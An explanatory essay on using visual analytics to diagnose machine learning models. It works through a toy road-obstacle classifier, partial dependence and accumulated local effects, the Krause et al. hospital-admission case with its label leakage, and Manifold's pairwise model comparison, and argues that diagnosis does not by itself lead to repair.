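# Diagnosing machine learning models with visual analytics, and why diagnosis does not by itself lead to repair

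## What it means to diagnose and to refine a model

Visual analytics is a way of analysing data through interactive pictures, which a computer redraws as a person selects, filters or changes something. Since about 2016, a growing number of researchers have applied it to machine learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 143 papers on this work from 2016 to 2022. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already collected 259, under a wider definition that includes displays of a model's output. Most users treat a model as a black box, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, so its developers improve it by slow trial and error. The practical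 motive for using visual analytics is that a good picture of the model's behaviour might show them where it goes wrong and what to change.

Seeing where a model goes wrong does not change the model. In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) reviewed several visual analytics tools for finding faults and concluded that the tools fall short of fixing what they reveal. Whether that conclusion was fair depends on what counts as finding or fixing a fault.

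### A small classifier

Suppose a carmaker wants a program that takes a single frame from a forward-facing camera and outputs whether the road ahead is "clear" or "blocked". This program is a classifier, which means it sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its input consists of features, which Wang and colleagues define in the standard way as "an individual measurable property", giving a person's age or income as examples. The features of a camera frame are the brightness values of its pixels. The correct answer for a frame is its label.

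The developers collect many labelled frames and divide them into training data and test data. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until the outputs match the labels in the training data as closely as possible. The developers hold back the test data until training is over, because a model can do well on the frames it was trained on and badly on new ones.

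The carmaker's model is a neural network, which computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes on a result, its activation. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Real networks can have thousands of neurons and millions of connections, but let the last hidden layer here have only two neurons, with activations between 0 and 1. The first, *h*₁, rises with the size of any dark shape on the road. The second, *h*₂, rises when there are dark specks high in the frame. The output layer combines them:

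*s* = 0.9 *h*₁ − 0.5 *h*₂

Any result below 0 counts as 0. The number *s* is the prediction score for "blocked". The developers choose a threshold of 0.5, so the program outputs "blocked" if *s* is 0.5 or higher and "clear" otherwise.

They then run the classifier on 10,000 test frames and count the results in a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones.

| | Output "clear" | Output "blocked" |
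|---|---|---|
| **Road clear** | 8,970 | 30 |
| **Road blocked** | 60 | 940 |

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs, here 9,910 out of 10,000, or 99.1%.

### Why accuracy does not show the cause of a failure

A program that ignored the camera and always output "clear" would reach 90% accuracy on the same frames, so a high accuracy can partly reflect how common one class is. The confusion matrix is more informative because it separates the 60 missed obstacles from the 30 false alarms, and a carmaker will care more about the missed obstacles. But the matrix doesn't show what those 60 frames have in common.

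Suppose that all 60 have birds in the sky, and that no other test frame does. Spinner and colleagues illustrate their framework with a similar invented case, in which a researcher's driving model is over 99% accurate but always fails when birds are visible. A symptom set is a group of inputs, such as these 60, on which the model's behaviour is wrong or suspicious.

To complete a diagnosis, the developers need to find the cause of the errors as well as the symptom set. In a frame with a blocked road and birds, both activations equal 1 and the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, just under the threshold. Without the birds it would be 0.9. The negative weight on *h*₂ therefore produces the error, but the developers still need to know why training led to that weight. Perhaps the training frames with birds came from open country, where the road was nearly always clear, and the specks became a spurious correlation,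 a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the model is used. Or perhaps the labellers made mistakes in one batch that happened to contain birds. Either cause would give the same 60 errors and the same 99.1%, but the first calls for new frames and the second for corrected labels.

Some errors do not come from a fault of this kind. Liu and colleagues describe a display of handwritten digits in which many misclassified images were hard even for people to classify, such as a 3 that closely resembled some of the 5s.

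### Understanding, diagnosis and refinement

The usual division of the field into three tasks comes from the same 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues. Understanding means finding out why models behave as they do and why they differ from one another. Diagnosis concerns a training process that "fails to converge or does not achieve an acceptable performance". Training has converged when further training changes little. Refinement means guiding experts as they improve a model's performance and robustness.

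Liu and colleagues give Squares as one example of a diagnosis tool. It draws each sample as a small box, arranges the boxes by prediction score, and makes the correct ones solid and the wrong ones striped. For the road classifier, it would put 60 striped boxes at 0.4, so the developers could at least see that these were near misses. As an example of refinement, they cite a system by Paiva and colleagues that lets a user pick training samples from a tree-shaped display. One user picked 43 samples, and the classifier trained on them reached 97.43% accuracy. Liu and colleagues give no figure for a classifier trained on a different selection, so it is hard to say how much the user's choice contributed.

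In this account, experts themselves apply the diagnosis to refinement. They learn why a model underperforms and then "wish to refine the model" with what they have learned.

The 2017 definition of diagnosis is too narrow to cover the road classifier, which converged and scored 99.1%. Later authors have used the term more broadly. Yuan and colleagues still define diagnosis by errors in training, but under that heading they also discuss tools for finished models: one for rankings that discriminate against a group, one for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the model misclassify them), and one for training data that an attacker has poisoned. Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, prefer the word "debugging" and use it for both identifying defects and addressing them, which obscures the difference between diagnosis and repair. The most useful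 definition of diagnosis is finding where a model fails and proposing a cause, whether during training or after it.

### Explanations and transition functions

Spinner and colleagues put the difference between diagnosis and refinement into a formal framework. A model state, in their terms, is one configuration of a trained model, with particular weights and other parameters. All the possible configurations together form a search space. Any operation that changes a property of a model state is a transition function,

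*f*: *MS*ₓ → *MS*ᵧ

where *MS*ₓ and *MS*ᵧ are the states before and after. Retraining a model moves it to another state. Changing its architecture, for instance by adding a layer, gives a different model with a search space of its own.

The framework's building block is the explainer, a module that takes in one or more model states. It can output an explanation for understanding and diagnosing the model, such as a picture, a verbal description or a simpler model that imitates the original, or a transition function for refining the model.

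An explanation does not contain a transition function, and the road classifier shows why. For a blocked road with birds, one can explain the score of 0.4 by splitting it into +0.9 from the shape on the road and −0.5 from the specks in the sky. This is a feature attribution, a statement of how much each part of the input contributed, and in this case it is exactly right. At least three changes are compatible with it:

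- The developers lower the threshold to 0.35. The frames with birds now pass at 0.4. But the shadow of a bridge, with *h*₁ at 0.4 and *h*₂ at 0, scores 0.36 and becomes a false alarm.
- They set the weight of −0.5 to zero, and the frames with birds score 0.9. But suppose that *h*₂ also responds to overhead signs, which raise *h*₁ to 0.7. The old score for a clear road under a sign was 0.13; the new one is 0.63, another false alarm.
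- They collect frames of blocked roads with birds and retrain. All the weights may move, and nobody can read the new values off the attribution.

Each change leads to a different state, and the two numbers in the explanation are no basis for choosing among them. An explanation also omits details of the model, so two networks with different weights in their earlier layers could yield the same attribution for the same frame. An edit that fixes one of them may not fix the other.

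Having a transition function is not enough either. The definition does not require *MS*ᵧ to be better than *MS*ₓ, and Spinner and colleagues allow the two to be equivalent. The definition is also narrower than the practice it describes. In their bird example, the researcher varies both architecture and parameters, but they say that changing the architecture means leaving the search space.

### Refinement and repair

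Refinement is any change to the data, features, training, architecture or weights that someone makes to improve a model. If the carmaker's developers eliminate the 30 false alarms, accuracy rises from 99.1% to 99.4%. The refinement is successful even though the car still misses every obstacle under a flock of birds.

Repair is a stricter notion. A repair is a refinement that removes a particular diagnosed fault, as fresh data confirm, without introducing unacceptable new faults. The strictness has precedents in a separate line of research on correcting neural networks. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) sets two goals: the model must become correct on a set of failure cases "and similar cases", and it must keep a given level of accuracy on a set of benchmark cases. *PRUNE* (2025) writes the first goal as an equation, *M*_R(*x*_r) = *y*_r, which means that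 the repaired model *M*_R gives the correct label *y*_r for every input *x*_r in the faulty set. Taken alone, the equation is too weak. A program that memorised the 60 frames with birds and their labels would satisfy it and still miss the next flock. (The word has a loose use as well: *PRUNE* also counts as repair a general improvement to a network of limited accuracy.)

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) expresses these demands as three measurements. Efficacy is the repaired network's accuracy on the inputs the repair was meant to fix. Generalization efficacy is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs that were not used in the repair. Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on dissimilar inputs. The paper does not count a method as a valid repair algorithm if its efficacy is below 100%.

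With the lower threshold, the classifier gets all 60 frames right, so efficacy is 100%. Suppose the developers film 100 more blocked roads with birds, and the old classifier gets all of them wrong while the new threshold catches 70. Generalization efficacy is then 70 points. Suppose too that 200 of the clear test frames contain bridge shadows, which now trigger false alarms. Accuracy on the 9,940 frames without birds drops from 99.7% to 97.7%, a drawdown of 2 points. These measurements alone don't determine whether the change is a repair, because someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed obstacle. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* makes the same point about medicine, where a missed illness is generally worse than a false alarm.

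Side effects like these are a general risk. Changing even a single weight can alter a network's output everywhere, according to *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), and a repair for one faulty input can undo an earlier repair for another.

### The 2019 claim

The tools that Spinner and colleagues list display different things. Prospector shows feature importance, Manifold shows how models react to real inputs, and AEVis shows how they react to adversarial ones. ActiVis displays the activations of neurons. RNNVis displays hidden states, the internal values that a network carries forward as it processes a text word by word. DQNViz searches for patterns in the actions of a program that learned a video game through rewards. DGMTracker follows the flow of data through image-generating networks during training, and iForest traces decision paths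 through random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. Spinner and colleagues write that all of these tools allow diagnosis but "fall short of addressing the identified issues in a subsequent refinement step".

That is one sentence in a survey of related work, written by researchers introducing a system with its own refinement step, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that the tools have no built-in function for changing a model, that their users made no changes, or that users made changes but nobody measured the result. The claim seems to conflict with the abstract of *Manifold* (2018), which already lists "refinement (verification)" as one of the three phases of its workflow, although listing a phase doesn't show that it was carried out.

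*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) gives an independent check on the 2019 claim. It is based on a close reading of 52 papers on visual analytics for machine learning, including those on six of the eight tools (all but Prospector and Manifold). In 27 of the papers, Subramonyam and Hullman found at least one change that somebody had actually made to a model, its data or its training, and in 15 an expert user had made one. One of their examples is DGMTracker, presented in *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017), where the change was to the training process. The 2019 claim is therefore false if it means that diagnosis with these tools never led to a change.

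The measured results support the claim better. Only 19 of the 52 papers described or quantified the effect of a change. That is a low count for a sample that should have favoured refinement, since Subramonyam and Hullman included only papers that explained how their tool could lead to changes in a model. Most of the 19 reported a change in overall accuracy or error. Such figures reveal little about the particular fault that someone set out to remove, as the carmaker's rise from 99.1% to 99.4% shows.

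## Feature importance in a hospital admission model

Prospector is one of the two tools on the 2019 list that Subramonyam and Hullman did not cover. In *Interacting with Predictions*, Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) presented it as an improvement on the usual report about a medical risk model, which gives each feature one importance number. Such a report doesn't show how the prediction depends on a feature's values, as Perer also points out in the slides *Data-Driven Healthcare*. A doctor who learns that glucose is important to a diabetes model still doesn't know whether the predicted risk rises steadily with glucose, jumps at some level, or falls.

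Prospector treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and output scores, so it works with any type of model. In 2017 Krause and a different group of colleagues used the same approach on a model of hospital admissions. They changed the data in response to what they found, measured the result, and decided against the model with the better score.

### Partial dependence

Prospector relies on partial dependence, a technique that Friedman introduced in 2001. For a feature *f* and a value *v*, it is

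*pdp*_f(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *pred*(*x*ᵢ), with *x*ᵢ_f = *v*

where *N* is the number of patients, *x*ᵢ is the row of data for patient *i*, and *pred* is the model's prediction score. To compute it, one gives every patient the value *v*, leaves all their other features alone, runs the model on each altered row and takes the average.

Perer illustrates this with eight patients. He sets the body mass index of all eight to 30 and leaves their glucose levels and earlier diagnoses unchanged. The model then classifies seven of them as sick, so the partial dependence at 30 is 7/8. Repeating the calculation for values from 15 to 35 gives a curve.

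Prospector also lets a user vary the features of one patient. It draws a bar for each feature, coloured by the risk that the model would predict at each value, with a circular marker at the patient's actual value. The user can drag the marker and see the score change immediately. In Perer's slides, one patient with a body mass index of 22 and a glucose level of 160 has a score of 0.95. Changing those values to 20 and 140 lowers the score to 0.45. Since both features changed, the user would have to vary them separately to learn which matters more. The drop only describes how the model responds to different inputs, so it doesn't mean that losing weight would make this patient healthier.

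A partial dependence curve can reveal a fault that an accuracy figure hides. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) gives an example in which predicted risk should have risen with glucose but instead dipped for patients whose glucose was average. A histogram below the curve showed that most patients had the average value, which is odd for a laboratory measurement. Many patients had no glucose result, and their missing values had been filled in with the average during data preparation, a practice called imputation. The imputed value gave no information about these patients' glucose or outcomes, and the model had learned to treat it differently from neighbouring values.

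This diagnosis includes both a symptom and a convincing cause, and it suggests some changes, such as a separate feature that marks a missing test. But Krause, Perer and Bertini don't describe a new imputation or a retrained model. The main evaluation of Prospector was a case study in which five data scientists spent four months on models that predict the onset of diabetes, using data on 4,000 patients. A case study like this can show that people found faults while using a tool, but not whether they would have found the same faults without it.

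### What goes wrong when features are correlated

Partial dependence changes one feature and leaves the rest as they are. If two features are correlated, many of the altered rows describe implausible patients, such as someone with a large adult's weight and a child's waist. The training data contains no such rows, so the model's scores for them are extrapolations.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrates this with 200 data points that have two nearly equal features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Calculating the partial dependence at *x*₁ = 0.3 requires combining 0.3 with every value of *x*₂ in the data, including values close to 0 and to 1, even though *x*₂ is always near 0.3 in the real data when *x*₁ is 0.3. A simple model with the right formula might still extrapolate well, but a flexible one, such as a regression tree, can give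 almost any score in a region without data. The average then mixes a few meaningful scores with many arbitrary ones.

One could instead average only over the patients whose *x*₁ really is near 0.3. This avoids the impossible rows but introduces another error. Suppose the model's score is simply *x*₂, so that *x*₁ has no effect at all. Patients with a higher *x*₁ also have a higher *x*₂, and the averaged score rises with *x*₁ anyway. Apley's solution is to average changes in the score, which he calls accumulated local effects:

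*ALE*(*x*₁) = ∫ E[∂*f*/∂*x*₁ | *x*₁ = *z*] d*z* − constant

The integral runs from the lowest value in the data up to *x*₁. In practice, the analyst divides the range of *x*₁ into short intervals. For each patient in an interval, the analyst subtracts the score at the lower end from the score at the upper end, keeping that patient's other features unchanged. The analyst averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. If the score is just *x*₂, every difference is zero and the curve is correctly flat.

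Accumulated local effects also have drawbacks. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the plots can look strange even for a simple linear model with interactions. The paper advises analysts to check for dependence between features before interpreting a model, and to interpret dependent features jointly. Dependence also affects some single-number importance scores, which come from shuffling one feature among the patients and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Earlier studies had found that these scores are too high for correlated features in random forests, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) attributes this to the unrealistic rows that shuffling creates.

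Prospector greys out values known to be impossible, and the marker snaps back if a user tries to select one. This helps with an impossible glucose level, but it helps less with two ordinary values that never occur together.

To explain a single prediction, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) looks for a simple model that is faithful to the classifier near that input (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). As *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes it, LIME makes altered copies of the input, collects the classifier's predictions for them, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original and fits a linear model to the weighted predictions. This gives one slope for each feature, valid only near this patient, whereas partial dependence gives a whole curve for one feature. LIME's altered copies can be unrealistic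 too.

### Explaining a prediction by removing medications

When emergency department doctors decide to admit a patient to the hospital, the patient waits about two hours while staff prepare a bed, and nobody else can use the emergency bed in the meantime. Predicting admissions early would let staff start sooner. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues spent a year on this problem at the NYU Langone Medical Center in New York, and described their work in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017). A doctor and a machine learning expert from the centre were among the co-authors, so the people who judged the tool had also helped to design it.

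The team wanted to predict admission from medication orders alone, because these are the earliest recorded sign of the outcome. Each feature is 1 if the patient received a particular medication and 0 otherwise. Most patients get only a few of the hundreds of medications, so a patient can be described by a short set of medication names.

To explain a prediction, Krause and colleagues adapted an algorithm by Martens and Provost:

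1. Compute the model's score for the patient's full set of medications.
2. Try removing each medication in turn, and note how much the score changes.
3. Take out the medication whose removal changes the score most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining medications until the score crosses the threshold and the predicted label flips.

The explanation is the set of medications that the algorithm removes. The algorithm never adds any, because an unrelated medication with a large effect could obscure the ones the patient received.

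Sometimes the algorithm reaches a plateau, where no single removal changes the score. For example, an invented patient takes two antibiotics and a painkiller, and a model gives a score of 0.7 if at least one antibiotic is present and 0.3 if neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts admission. Removing any one of the three medications leaves the score at 0.7, so the original algorithm stops without finding an explanation. The 2017 version removes a medication at random and continues. Suppose it removes the painkiller, then the first antibiotic, then the second, which lowers the score to 0.3. A clean-up step then discards every medication that did not contribute to the change in prediction. Putting the painkiller back leaves the score at 0.3, so the step discards it, and the explanation consists of the two antibiotics.

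In other cases the label never flips, even with no medications left. The original algorithm skips these patients, but Krause and colleagues wanted an explanation for every patient, so they used the patient's full set of medications. They reasoned that all of them were necessary for the prediction. This is doubtful, because if the label stays the same without any medications, none of them was necessary. A row labelled "ibuprofen" can therefore include some patients whose prediction depended on ibuprofen and others for whom it made no difference but was the only medication they received.

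The method also has an extrapolation problem. Every patient in the first data set received medication. For a patient who received only one drug, the algorithm has to compute the model's score on an empty set, an input unlike any in the training data.

### The three views

The team's interface has three linked panels. The first, the Statistical Summary View, shows a histogram of the prediction scores, a confusion matrix and a curve of the model's overall performance. A user who notices many errors around one score can select that bar of the histogram and open the second panel with only those patients.

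The second panel, the Explanation Explorer, groups patients who have the same explanation. Each row shows a group's medications, its counts of correct and incorrect predictions, its size and an odds ratio, which measures how strongly membership of the group is associated with admission. The user can sort the rows by size or odds ratio, search for a medication, or filter out small groups. Long explanations that cover only a few patients each are a warning sign that the model may have memorised individual cases.

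The user can open the Item Level Inspector from any row. This table has a column for each medication and a row for each distinct combination of medications, so the user can compare patients who have the same explanation but different outcomes. If two rows contain the same medications and differ only in the outcome, no model trained on these features can predict both correctly.

### Which medications predict admission

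The first data set covered 5,980 patients and 398 different medications. The hospital admitted 28% of the patients. The team trained models on 1,196 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,784.

They measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of admitted patients the model correctly flags against the share of discharged patients it wrongly flags. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient scores higher than a randomly chosen discharged one, with a tie counting as half. The best model, a multilayer perceptron (a type of neural network), had a test AUC of 0.80.

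The team then filtered the Explanation Explorer to groups of more than 20 patients. This left 2,201 patients, fewer than half of the test set, of whom the hospital had admitted 624. The odds ratio compares a group with the rest of the patients in view:

*OR* = (*p*ₑ / *n*ₑ) / (*p*ₜ / *n*ₜ)

Here *p*ₑ and *n*ₑ are the numbers of admitted and discharged patients in the group, and *p*ₜ and *n*ₜ are the numbers among the remaining patients. The 95% confidence interval is

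exp( ln *OR* ± 1.96 √(1/*p*ₑ + 1/*n*ₑ + 1/*p*ₜ + 1/*n*ₜ) )

The hospital admitted 136 of the 185 patients whose explanation is vancomycin, an antibiotic, and discharged 49. It admitted 488 of the other 2,016 patients and discharged 1,528. The odds ratio is (136/49) / (488/1,528), or about 8.7. The square root in the second formula is 0.175, which gives an interval from 6.2 to 12.2.

Krause and colleagues plot the odds ratios as dots on a logarithmic scale without printing the values. The ratios and intervals in this table, like those for vancomycin above, are calculated from their counts.

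| Explanation | Admitted, out of all in the group | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin | 136 of 185 | 8.7 | 6.2 to 12.2 |
| Sodium chloride | 99 of 313 | 1.2 | 0.93 to 1.56 |
| Diatrizoate meglumine | 31 of 103 | 1.1 | 0.71 to 1.68 |
| Ibuprofen | 13 of 231 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.23 |

The vancomycin and ibuprofen groups made medical sense to the team. Doctors give vancomycin for infections that often need a hospital stay, and ibuprofen for pain that often turns out to be harmless.

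Sodium chloride was the most common explanation, but its interval includes 1, so it was not a significant indicator of admission. That also made sense, because sodium chloride is the salt solution in an intravenous drip, which hydrates patients and carries other drugs into the bloodstream, so its use is weak evidence of what is wrong with them. The model still used it in its predictions. In the Item Level Inspector, the team saw that the model predicted discharge for patients who had received only the drip, and admission for those who had also received certain other drugs. The counts imply that the model missed 93 of the 99 admitted patients in the group.

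The odds ratio is calculated from the true outcomes, not the model's predictions. It shows how informative a group is, while the model's errors are listed in a separate column. For vancomycin, the odds ratio was high, but the model predicted admission for the whole group and was wrong about 49 patients.

### The cause of the errors

Sorting the rows by how close their odds ratio was to 1 brought the weakest groups to the top. One group consisted of 25 patients on ipratropium bromide and albuterol sulfate, two medications for lung disease. The hospital had admitted 7 of them, or 28%, the same rate as in the whole data set. These patients had received no other medication, so their input data were identical. A model has to give identical inputs the same score, and the best it can do is predict discharge for all 25 and be wrong 7 times. Training for longer or choosing another algorithm wouldn't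 help.

Diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast medium that patients receive before certain scans, had a similar problem with a more specific cause. An order for it shows that a doctor wanted to check something, but the model doesn't have the scan's results. Other drugs in the patient's record don't resolve the uncertainty, since they also reflect what the doctor suspected before the scan.

This is a much better diagnosis than "the model makes mistakes on patients who had a scan" because it identifies the missing information and explains why its absence leads to errors. Results from other models support it. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest both reached a test AUC of 0.79. If the neural network were at fault, a different type of model would probably do noticeably better or worse. The team noted that the medications in the test set could separate the scan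 patients a little better, but they rejected such a rule because it would probably fit only those patients.

### The attempted repair

The team decided to add each patient's final diagnosis. They considered other features, such as age, sex and how the patient had arrived, but thought these might raise accuracy without resolving the ambiguous groups. They knew from the start that waiting for the final diagnosis, which comes late in a patient's visit, would leave less time to prepare a bed.

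Adding diagnoses required a new data set. It was much larger, with 154,580 patients, 1,709 medications and 15,422 diagnoses. The team trained on 30,916 patients and tested on 123,664, of whom the hospital had admitted 20%. They first trained models without the diagnoses, to compare with the old data. The test AUCs were as follows.

| Model | First data set | New data, medications only | New data, with diagnoses |
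|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The drop from 0.80 to 0.68 was unexpected, because the features were of the same kind and the model had far more patients to learn from. The histogram in the Statistical Summary View had a tall spike at a single score. When the team examined the spike in the Explanation Explorer, they found 62,776 patients with no recorded medication, about half of the test set. The next largest group had about 2,000 patients.

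The model predicted discharge for all 62,776 patients, but the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them. As with the lung patients, nothing in the data distinguished these patients from one another. They make up 46% of the admitted patients in the test set and 52% of the discharged ones. If we pick one admitted and one discharged patient at random, both come from this group almost a quarter of the time (0.46 × 0.52 ≈ 0.24), and the model gives them the same score.

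Krause and colleagues suspected an error in capturing the data because so many patients had empty records. The first data set had left out patients without medication. When the team removed them from the new data set too, the best test AUC went back up to 0.80, which is good evidence that including these patients caused the drop. It doesn't explain why the records were empty, and Krause and colleagues don't report a cause. They kept these patients in the data for the rest of the study.

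Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.88 and removed the ambiguous medications from the explanations. Part of the AUC gain probably came from patients with empty medication records, whom the model could now distinguish by their diagnoses. The paper gives no AUC for a model that includes diagnoses but excludes these patients, so we can't separate this gain from any gain due to resolving the ambiguous medications. It also doesn't report the error rate among scan patients before and after the change, which would directly test whether the diagnosed fault was gone.

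### Label leakage

In the Explanation Explorer, the team saw that almost all explanations now consisted of diagnoses. Most medications no longer affected the predictions. The hospital had admitted 114 of the 115 patients in the sepsis group (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection) and 290 of the 293 in the group with a blocked small bowel.

The cause was label leakage, meaning that the input features contain information recorded when or after the outcome was decided. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they settle on the final diagnosis, so by the time the model could use the diagnosis, the doctor would already know whether to admit the patient. Krause and colleagues compare the new model to an approximate lookup table of admission rates by diagnosis.

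The explanation for the largest group in the new model, with 2,619 patients, was the diagnosis "unspecified". The team learned that the hospital had once allowed doctors to omit the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so a blank entry was partly a consequence of admission. Because the hospital had since changed the policy, the pattern would be of little use for new patients. Only 2,105 of the 2,619 had been admitted, and the team couldn't explain the missing diagnoses of the other 514.

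Testing on held-out patients doesn't detect this kind of leak, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and their final diagnoses were equally complete. In the emergency department, the model would have to make its prediction before the final diagnosis was recorded. The AUC of 0.88 correctly measures how well the model reconstructs past decisions, but the hospital needed a model that could predict them in advance.

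The team concluded that the weaker model, based only on medications, was more useful in practice. Its users would know where it was reliable, so they could act early on a confident prediction, such as one for a patient on vancomycin, and wait for the doctor's decision on a patient who had received a contrast medium. This conclusion was a judgment, because the study did not measure how much waiting time either model would save. But the argument from timing doesn't depend on that measurement, since a prediction that arrives with the doctor's decision saves no time.

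The diagnosis led to a refinement with a large measured gain, but not to a repair, because the new features that removed the ambiguity also defeated the model's purpose. The team did learn when to trust the old model, and they made some observations about the hospital. For instance, they found patients who had been sent home despite medications that a doctor would associate with a serious condition.

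### Should the tool change the model?

Spinner and colleagues complain that diagnosis tools stop short of refinement, and this workflow does so deliberately. Krause and colleagues call refinement the obvious next step but leave it outside their system. One practical reason is that the modellers they worked with already had their own software and habits for building models, and a diagnosis tool that left these alone was easier to adopt than one meant to replace them.

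Their other reason is that many of the problems they found would have remained if they had trained a better model on the same data. The model needed a new feature to handle the lung patients, the empty records called for an investigation into how the hospital captured its data, and the leak required the team to reconsider what information a prediction could use and when. A button for adjusting the model would not have helped with any of these. Krause and colleagues argue that visual analytics should do more to help people explore alternative data and features, whereas most systems assume one fixed data set.

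Supporters of interactive machine learning argue that a person who sees a mistake should be able to correct the model on the spot. In EluciDebug, a system by Kulesza and colleagues, users refine a classifier's predictions by working directly with its structure, which also helps them understand how it makes them. *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) describes BrainCel, a similar system for spreadsheets. Its linked views show the model's confidence and how well the training examples cover the possible inputs, so that users can add examples where they are needed. *BEAMES* (Das, Cashman and colleagues) lets users steer several models at once, because the one they are adjusting may be wrong for the task.

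The argument for direct control has some merit even in the hospital case. A proposed cause is only a hypothesis until someone makes a change and checks the result. The team confirmed the effect of the empty records by removing those patients and retraining the model, and a tool with this function built in would have made the check quicker. Direct control also suits faults caused by too few examples of some kind, if the user can supply more.

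It would not have solved the main problem, however, because steering cannot separate patients whose records are identical. Quick feedback might even have made the leak worse, since a user who added the diagnoses and immediately saw the AUC rise by 0.20 would have had good reason to keep them. The team rejected the change because they examined the new explanations and knew when doctors write down a diagnosis, which the AUC does not reflect.

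Krause and colleagues don't claim their approach is right for every setting, and they leave it to future research to find where each approach is more suitable. They also describe a model they would have preferred to both of theirs, which would rely on medications and use diagnoses only in ambiguous cases, but ordinary training did not produce it. Methods that penalise a model for using unwanted features might come closer, though predictions for ambiguous cases would still have to wait for a diagnosis.

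## Comparing models on real inputs with Manifold

In the hospital study, three types of model reached almost the same AUC, but models with the same overall score can be wrong about different patients. Manifold is a tool for comparing models one input at a time. Jiawei Zhang and David Ebert of Purdue University presented it in the paper *Manifold* with three colleagues from Uber.

Like Prospector, Manifold treats every model as a black box, but it never alters an input. It uses only real inputs, their true labels and each model's outputs, so no model has to score an implausible patient. However, Manifold can't show what a model would do if an input were different, so users can infer causes only from correlations.

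### Two models in one scatterplot

Suppose two models, A and B, predict whether Edgar Allan Poe, H. P. Lovecraft or Mary Shelley wrote a passage. Manifold draws a scatterplot for each pair of models and each author, with one point per passage. In the Lovecraft plot, a point's horizontal distance from the centre is the score A gives to Lovecraft, and its vertical distance is the score B gives to him. The point lies to the right of the centre if A chooses Lovecraft and to the left otherwise, and above the centre if B chooses Lovecraft and below it otherwise. Blue points are passages Lovecraft wrote, and red points are passages by the other two authors.

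For example, if A gives Lovecraft a score of 0.8 on a passage by Poe and B gives Lovecraft 0.1, the passage becomes a red point at (0.8, −0.1), in the lower right. The minus sign only means that B chose another author.

| Position | Who chooses Lovecraft | Blue point | Red point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | A and B | Both right | Both wrong |
| Upper left | Only B | A wrong, B right | A right, B wrong |
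| Lower left | Neither | Both wrong | Both right |
| Lower right | Only A | A right, B wrong | A wrong, B right |

"Right" here means right about whether Lovecraft wrote the passage. If A chooses Poe and B chooses Shelley, the point falls in the lower left, a region that Zhang and colleagues count as agreement. The user has to look at the Poe or the Shelley plot to see that the models disagree.

Twelve models form 66 pairs, so one plot per pair for each of three authors would make 198 plots. To keep this manageable, the user can compare one model with the other eleven, or show only the passages that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The user can select a whole quadrant or draw a loop around some points, and Manifold highlights the same passages in the other plots.

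The selected points can form a symptom set. Zhang and colleagues give the example of inputs on which a new model does badly and the others do well.

### Disagreement as a diagnostic signal

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true label. If we know the label, the disagreement also gives a hint about the cause. No model could have separated the hospital's lung patients, because their records were identical. But when one model succeeds where another fails, the inputs probably contain the necessary information, and the fault is more likely to lie in the failing model or in how its developers encoded the features. A single correct answer may be luck, so the hint is more reliable for a group of inputs than for one.

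Disagreement can also help developers choose models for an ensemble, a combination of several models whose predictions are merged into one. Zhang and colleagues suggest a score for how well two models complement each other:

score = (*N*₂ + *N*₄ − *N*₁ − *N*₃) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃ + *N*₄)

*N*₂ and *N*₄ count the points in the two quadrants where the models disagree, and *N*₁ and *N*₃ count the points where they agree. If two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 inputs, the score is (100 − 900)/1,000 = −0.8. A higher score means more disagreement, but not necessarily a more useful model to add to an ensemble. In a task with two classes, a model that flips a coin disagrees with any other model about half the time, so it scores about 0, which is higher than −0.8. Developers would still have to build and test the ensemble.

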